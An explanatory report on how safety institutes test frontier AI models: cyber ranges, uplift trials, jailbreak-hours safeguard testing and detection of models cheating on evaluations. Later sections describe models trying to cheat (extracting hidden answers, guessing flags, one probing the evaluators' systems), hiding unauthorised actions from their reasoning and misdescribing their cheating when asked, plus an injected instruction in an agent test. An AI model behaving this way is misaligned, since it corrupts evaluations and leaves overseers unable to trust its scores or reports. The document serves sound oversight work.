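Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, probably because their usual budgets were already large and the researchers at most doubled them. The HealthBench result is more informative, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has nothing to check it against. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

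METR (2026) draws a practical rule from the same pattern. A model's plain score is enough if it has stopped rising with spending, but the measure has to account for spending if the score is still rising. To keep the cost of checking down, a joint team can run just a few of its hardest tasks at a very large budget and see whether scores stop rising. On AISI's hacking tasks, scores were still rising for all ten models in the study, even at 50 million tokens, so they underestimate the models' limits.

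### Claude Mythos Preview on the first two ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks measure one skill at a time, but a real intruder must complete dozens of linked steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI began building its own cyber ranges because the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

The Last Ones has about 20 computers across four sections of a company network. The model starts with access to the network, and the 32 steps run from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI planted the weaknesses along this path.

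AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress when attempts reached the 100-million-token limit.

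The model failed on Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the simulation and never reached the industrial equipment. Its score of zero therefore gave less assurance than it seemed to that power stations and factories were safe from the model. The institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

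AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. Neither range had defenders, and a model that set off alarms could score as well as one that avoided them, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

### The Astra models on Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate Windows systems for the office, administration and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software automatically blocks suspicious programs.

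The model gets a Linux computer connected to this network, but no passwords and no instructions beyond the goal. AISI did not plant a route to the goal. The model has no internet access, so it can't look anything up.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
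| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra attempt ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

The two Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater problem-solving ability. The earlier ranges had planted routes, which may partly explain the difference, because a model had less need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol also needed to do research on Zero Energy and still failed, which supports AISI's interpretation.

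Several conditions limit what follows from the result, and they limit it in different ways.

**Extra starting access.** The router error let the models send messages that appeared to come from inside the network, so they didn't first have to break into the computers that face the outside world. In a passage quoted by Mathur, AISI called this starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore no evidence that the models could have got through the outer defences, but it is still good evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in. Intruders often get in by deceiving a single employee with a convincing email. The router error probably doesn't explain the difference between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage.

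Zero Energy had no active defenders, which is probably its biggest difference from a well-run company. The median GPT-6.2 Astra attempt lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a competent security team to notice something and start disconnecting machines. How much the lack of defenders matters depends on how easily such a team could have detected the models, which the success rate doesn't measure.

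**Safeguards off.** AISI tested versions that don't refuse to hack, so the result doesn't show how easily an ordinary customer could do the same.

The test also had smaller gaps. Help Net Security reported that the range lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had turned off Windows protections including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details from theft, and that may have made it easier to move between computers. The goal was narrow, since the models didn't have to steal research or damage anything.

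The result is still impressive. In April, the best models completed the attack on a weak network with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts. By November, the best models broke into a hardened network with no planted route on every attempt.

### What a handful of attempts can show

Ranges are slow to run, so teams usually make only about ten attempts, and chance plays a large part in the score. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that never succeeds, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

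If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty. If a model fails all 50 attempts, the limit is 6%. For larger numbers, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The last column below gives this probability for the highest plausible success rate in each row.

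| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 50 | 6% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate could be zero. But ten failures in a row are a poor basis for telling a minister that a model can't do something. Even after 50 failures, the model could still be likely to succeed at least once in 20 more tries.

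The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A model may always succeed against one network in 20 and always fail against the other 19. Its average success rate is also 5%, but retrying the same network won't change the result. A real company might also notice the first few attempts and improve its defences. On the other hand, a human attacker can study a failed attempt and give the model a hint.

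Perfect scores also leave the true success rate uncertain. Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, and 11 out of 11 with a rate as low as 76%. AISI can say that both Astra models are reliable on Zero Energy, but it can't say that one is more reliable than the other.

Repeating a task reduces uncertainty only about that task. A thousand runs of Zero Energy would give a very accurate success rate for that task but little evidence of how the model would perform against a company that keeps its systems in the cloud. To learn about hacking in general, a team needs more tasks, ideally of different kinds. AISI has released a statistical tool, HiBayES, that accounts for the grouping of attempts within tasks when estimating a model's ability.

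### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Small samples mattered again in July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by the 27th. The two institutes published preliminary results on the 23rd, so they had at most a week to test it after the public release.

In 2024 the same two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 on different tasks and disagreed about how good it was at hacking. This time they published a single set of results under both names. That is easier for officials to use, but readers can't check one institute's figures against the other's.

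Most of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model attempts a series of increasingly serious steps, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target's computer. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But K3 never completed the final step, while the leading models completed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

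On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best models the institutes had tested earlier finished it in 6 and 7.

K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If K3 were as good as the model that scored 6 out of 10, it would still do this much worse than that model about 3% of the time, so the completions alone are decent but not overwhelming evidence of a gap. K3 also did worse on the average number of steps and on ExploitBench, and all these results together are convincing evidence that it was behind.

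Refusals don't seem to explain the gap either. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

The size of the gap is less certain. CAISI combines results from many tasks into one ability score, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it would solve the task about 9% of the time. The other models' scores drew on several kinds of hacking, but K3's drew only on ExploitBench because the way the model was hosted restricted what the institutes could run. CAISI therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error, but if K3 happened to be unusually bad at writing exploits, its overall score would still be too low.

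K3 trails the leading models but could still do harm. It finished The Last Ones once, so it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself. If its true success rate is about 10%, someone who runs it seven times has a better than even chance of at least one success.

### What a shared test revealed about method

The largest attempt to run the same agent tests in several countries involved nine public bodies, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that finding problems with the methods mattered more than the models' scores. The AI Security Institute, which led the part on hacking, said this was because earlier exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

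Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants tested two models as agents on 158 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, in nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

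Even preparing common tests took a lot of judgement. Many public tasks came from benchmarks for chatbots, so the participants rewrote questions such as "how can I do this" as instructions to do it. They translated the tasks and the tools into eight languages. The tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the tools were harder because they consist of code, and programmers in different countries leave different parts of their code in English.

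The tools were also fake, so an agent that called a payment tool got a plausible reply but moved no money. This kept the tests safe but made them somewhat less realistic. In some of the original benchmarks, a language model had made up the tools' replies during the test. The participants replaced these with fixed, handwritten tools because two agents could otherwise get different replies to the same action, making it unclear whether a difference in scores came from the agents or the tools.

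Two further models judged whether each agent had passed, and people who spoke each language marked the same transcripts. The exercise measured how often judge and human disagreed. This is a good check that a single institute might skip if it lacked time or speakers of a language such as Telugu. However, the human markers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreeing and made the judges look more accurate than they were. Hiding the verdicts from the human markers would fix this.

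An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright, but it failed an innocent one if it refused. That seems right, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. On vague or unintentionally risky requests, however, an agent also failed if it couldn't work its tools. A clumsy agent could therefore get the same safety score as a reckless one, and a more capable version of it would look safer without being more careful. The markers recorded why each agent failed, so an institute can distinguish incompetence from recklessness by reporting those reasons alongside the pass rate.

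## Measuring help to human users and the strength of safeguards

Capability tests measure a model working by itself, but for many of the worst risks a person would have to do part of the work. A model that answers virology questions better than a virologist may be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. That person might not know what to ask, might not notice a wrong answer, or could contaminate the culture even with a correct one. The model may also be repeating what anyone could find with a search engine, in which case it adds little to the danger despite its high score.

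Evaluators call the difference that AI makes to people's performance "uplift". They measure it in experiments called uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

### Designing an uplift study

As with human baselines, the participants should resemble the attacker in the risk model. The comparison group can normally use the internet, because a real attacker already has access to it. The organisers should assign people to the groups at random, since volunteers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. They also have to keep AI away from the comparison group, which is harder now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

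The task has to be harmless but still require the skills whose absence would hold an attacker back. Participants need enough time that failure is evidence they couldn't do the task. Assessors should be able to score the outcome without knowing who had AI, ideally giving credit for partial progress.

Small studies are cheaper but provide much weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic study in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. The institute listed no uplift trial for the other six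 developers it covered.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

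The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the tasks used unrelated materials so that they did not form a dangerous project when combined. For each task, participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

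An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but neither could message anyone for help. The AI group could also use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

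The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial, was finishing the three central tasks: cells, DNA and virus.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

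The P-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. By that standard, there was no significant difference in the main outcome, or in any individual task when the comparison included everybody. The P-value in the last row is below 0.05, but that comparison leaves out 25 people after the random assignment, and it is one of several that could have met the threshold by chance.

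Nine successes among 153 people are too few to support firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome ranges from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were far harder than expected. On the second day, they had to relax the standard for moving on from the pipetting task because so few people met it.

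At the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 900 participants to have a 90% chance.

Partial progress was more informative. Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew its cells about six days sooner. A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It still seems most likely that AI gave a modest benefit, mostly in getting started.

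The AI group struggled most with joining DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. It first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

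### Why the result doesn't carry over to later models

The trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 with 15 days left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four, so most of the work involved older models. A better model can avoid mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues pointed to newer biology tools that already made fewer of them. Users may also get better at working with the models. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can be much easier to diagnose than a beginner's description.

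Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The participants were novices, so the trial didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That doesn't contradict the trial, which involved different models and users, but it is a good reason not to reassure a minister with results from 2025.

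### Comparing the trial with results from AISI

AISI's results look more worrying at first. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that when non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set compared with those using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54% of the AI group would have.

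*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. On one benchmark, which tested long-form virology, the group without AI scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance. That doesn't fit well with AISI's result, which also came from long written virology work.

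Both studies measured work on a screen, so their results are compatible with those of the Massachusetts trial. AI can help a great deal with finding and writing instructions but much less with carrying them out. The findings on DNA are also consistent. AISI found that models could retrieve the right sequences from online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, because they made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

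AISI has also run laboratory studies. It reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed. The published summary gives no success rate for a group without AI. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who are keen or quick to learn may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell-growing task and found no clear sign of it.

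### Trials take longer than models last

Uplift studies are probably the best evidence of how much a model helps people, but their results come late. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, after recruitment and training, and published six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. No developer has offered a government team a test window long enough for a trial like this one, so its result could not inform the release of the models it studied.

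The AI Security Institute has suggested a way round this. A trial can show roughly how capable a model has to be before it gives people a worrying amount of help, and cheaper automated tests can then track whether new models have reached that level. This is sensible, but it relies on a given score continuing to correspond to about the same amount of help. In 2025 models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks while giving novices modest help with lab work. If the next models are much better at guiding beginners, the same score could mean much more help, so researchers have to keep repeating the trials.

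A team could save some time by keeping a laboratory, an approved protocol and a list of volunteers ready. It could also use partial progress as the main outcome, which requires fewer participants than counting the few who finish everything. But cells still take days to grow, so preparation cannot shorten several weeks of laboratory work to one week.

### Expert red teaming

Expert red teaming is quicker than a trial because it needs only a few specialists, who probe the model by hand. At the AI Security Institute, these specialists work from either a fixed scenario or an open-ended goal.

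Specialists can follow up an odd answer in ways an automated question set can't. A chemist who sees a plausible but wrong instruction can challenge it and see whether the model corrects itself. Specialists can also recognise when a harmless-looking answer supplies the one missing piece of information that matters.

A test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows what persistent experts can find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI put specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents on one team in July 2025. They found two new security flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker. Evaluators following a checklist would probably have stopped there, but further analysis showed that the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and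 impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Expert red teaming is hard to repeat because the results depend heavily on the expert. Two virologists will ask different questions, and the same virologist will ask better ones the second time. If a newer model then seems more dangerous, the cause may be the model or the expert's practice. Running each scenario only once, as the AI Security Institute usually does, adds to the uncertainty. Teams could reduce these problems by having two specialists work separately without knowing which model they are testing, and by replaying the most worrying conversations many times. Replaying works much better for fixed scenarios than for open-ended goals.

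An expert's judgment is also a poor guide to how much a novice would benefit. Experts notice errors and know what to ask next, skills that Hong and colleagues thought their participants might lack. Red teaming and uplift studies therefore work best together, and companies sometimes use both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an uplift trial on virology protocols, expert red teaming, and separate red teaming with CAISI.

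### What a safeguard test measures

A model's abilities pose less risk to the public if its safeguards reliably stop attackers from using them. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers would then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests and decide whether all this is enough. Without a stated requirement, nobody can judge whether a filter failed when a team gets past it.

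The simplest measure of safeguards is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and a second is the share of harmless requests it allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both figures from tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more legitimate requests, allowing 95.3% of harmless ones compared with Sol's 99%.

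A refusal rate for ordinary requests doesn't show how well a system would resist someone determined to get past its safeguards. Developers also run fixed sets of known attacks, but these overstate how well new models resist attack. On one of OpenAI's sets, covering high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI had used attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which suggests that the improvement is real, but none of the attacks targeted Astra's own weaknesses.

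Government teams therefore also measure how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. AISI's specialists look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and record how many hours they spend before finding one. An attack counts only if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, because inaccurate answers are not much use to an attacker.

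AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's. Progress elsewhere was uneven. Biology was among the best-defended subjects, and basic attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, since differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

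Hours to failure is a useful but rough measure. It comes from a few people who get faster with practice, and one lucky idea can shorten it. If a team runs out of time without succeeding, the result is only a minimum. For Astra, four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that the company then addressed. A report that testers found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing what they had access to and how long they tried.

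### From hours of effort to a decision

Safeguards that take seven hours to break seem better than ones that take 10 minutes, but it isn't clear whether seven hours is enough. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose using the measured effort to model how many attackers would give up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year want to misuse an AI model and that 5% of those who get its help would succeed, so ten succeed. If defeating the safeguards takes so much skilled work that 90% of them give up, only one succeeds. But if somebody posts a working attack online, the others can copy it and the number goes back to ten. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends that developers keep measuring the risk after release, for example by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and respond if it rises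 too far. The estimate of how many people give up is probably the weakest part of this calculation, because there is hardly any data on it.

This approach doesn't suit open models because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't fix copies that other people are running. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

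### How findings reached OpenAI and Anthropic

Safeguard testing changes products more directly than the institutes' other work does. AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and responded by changing the product, retraining some of its filters and improving how it enforces its rules.

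OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Some attacks still worked, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. AISI could continue only because OpenAI had switched off bans for its account. AISI's hours alone therefore understate how hard the same attack would be for an outsider.

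Both institutes also tested Anthropic's filters for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and the teams were in touch daily at the busiest times. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually. In one case it restructured its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attack, which is probably the most valuable outcome either company described.

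These accounts come from the two companies, which have the most to gain from a favourable account. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are both very short and refer readers to the companies' websites for details. There are good reasons to keep attacks secret, but the institutes could have published how many weaknesses they found, how serious these were and how many remained unfixed.

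In a later case from 2026, AISI spent six expert hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and reported that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found. But AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received was misconfigured.

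## Checking whether behaviour under test can be trusted

A test can give the wrong answer even when the team has chosen good tasks and allowed enough time. The model may cheat and get a higher score than its ability deserves, which is mostly a problem for capability evaluations. It may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is mostly a problem for tests of how a model tends to behave.

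A model that recognises it is being tested could also distort its ability scores by doing badly on purpose. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating.

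### How often models try to cheat

Evaluators define cheating differently. CAISI's *Background* to its work on the subject, from late 2025, counts any solution the evaluator did not intend, even if the model broke no written rule. For example, CAISI once asked GPT-4o to disable a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring software recorded a success. CAISI's instructions had not required the model to use the flaw, but the score still measured the wrong thing. It also made comparisons unfair, because a model that tried only the intended approach would have scored lower.

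The British definition is narrower. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating only if it is out of scope or against the rules. Neither institute requires intent to deceive.

AISI measured how often five models tried to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks without being prompted to. Another language model, the monitor, read the full record of each run and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

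| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 out of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

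AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. But it tested only five models from two companies, which is not much evidence either way. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work CAISI describes, found that more capable models generally cheated more. They used versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve legitimately, so any success had to be cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. AISI's most extreme case also came from an impossible task, but AISI had made it impossible by misconfiguring it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

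The table shows rates of attempted cheating, and most attempts fail. CAISI found the same pattern when it searched its old records. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 used published answers it found online to solve a challenge three times, and o3 did so once. All 14 models CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess a flag on at least one challenge, and no guess worked. So a score can be sound even if the model tried to cheat in many of the runs behind it. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated those results.

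### Why the rates are minimums

AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, it ran the monitor on examples that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

This check probably overstates how much cheating the monitor catches, because the examples people find by hand are likely to be the more obvious ones and exclude any cheating that human reviewers missed. False alarms raise the measured rates, so the rates are minimums only if the monitor misses more cheating than it wrongly reports.

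Asking the model would take much less effort, but AISI found it unreliable. When asked about their cheating, models said it was wrong less than half the time. Often they described the forbidden action but said it was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Whether the model is mistaken or lying hardly matters to someone trying to correct a score, because the error in the result is the same.

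Reading the model's chain of thought is not enough either, so a monitor also has to examine what the model did. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much it reasons before each action, and it wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some models also considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

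### Correcting a score for cheating

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and appears to solve it in 40 runs, and the monitor flags 10 of those as cheating. Subtracting the flagged runs leaves 30 valid solutions, but that is too many if the monitor misses some cheating. If it catches 80% of cheating and raises no false alarms, the 10 flags represent about 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 cheated runs, which leaves 27 or 28 valid solutions.

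The answer depends heavily on how good the monitor is.

| Share of cheating the monitor catches | False alarms among the 10 flags | Estimated cheated runs | Estimated valid solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 80% | 0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If 16 runs had involved cheating, a monitor that catches 80% of such runs would still flag 10 or fewer of them about 8% of the time, so the number of valid solutions could plausibly be as low as 24.

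Even a perfect count of valid solutions doesn't quite measure ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. If the 12.5 cheated runs in every 100 count as failures, the success rate is 27.5%. Leaving them out raises it to 31% (27.5 out of 87.5), and counting them as successes raises it to 40%. The model's real ability is probably somewhere in that range, but the transcripts aren't enough to determine where.

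### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced the same choice when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, and its results differed much more depending on the choice. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and access to the raw chain of thought. On its software tasks, METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

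METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

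The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. A time horizon near the limit of a test suite depends mostly on a few long tasks, so a handful of results can change it by a lot. A plain success rate, like the one in the invented example, would have changed much less.

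METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule gives the most cautious-looking number, but it assumes the model would have failed every task it cheated on. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that OpenAI had fallen behind, which the evidence doesn't support.

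METR still believed that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement seems reasonable, but it rested on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's own measurement could not provide an independent check on the company when one would have been most useful.

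OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

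### Reviewing transcripts and closing loopholes

Teams find most cheating by reading transcripts, but there are far too many for people to read in full. If the transcripts of GPT-5.4's 475 runs averaged 30 pages each, they would total more than 14,000 pages.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several language models review transcripts for cheating. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. It reports any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system averages the reviewers' ratings, and CAISI reported detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI published.

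Giving the reviewers the intended solution was especially useful. Test designers hide flags in many ways, so without it the reviewers often mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends starting with reviewers that report too many cases, because people can throw out false alarms but never see the cases that the reviewers miss.

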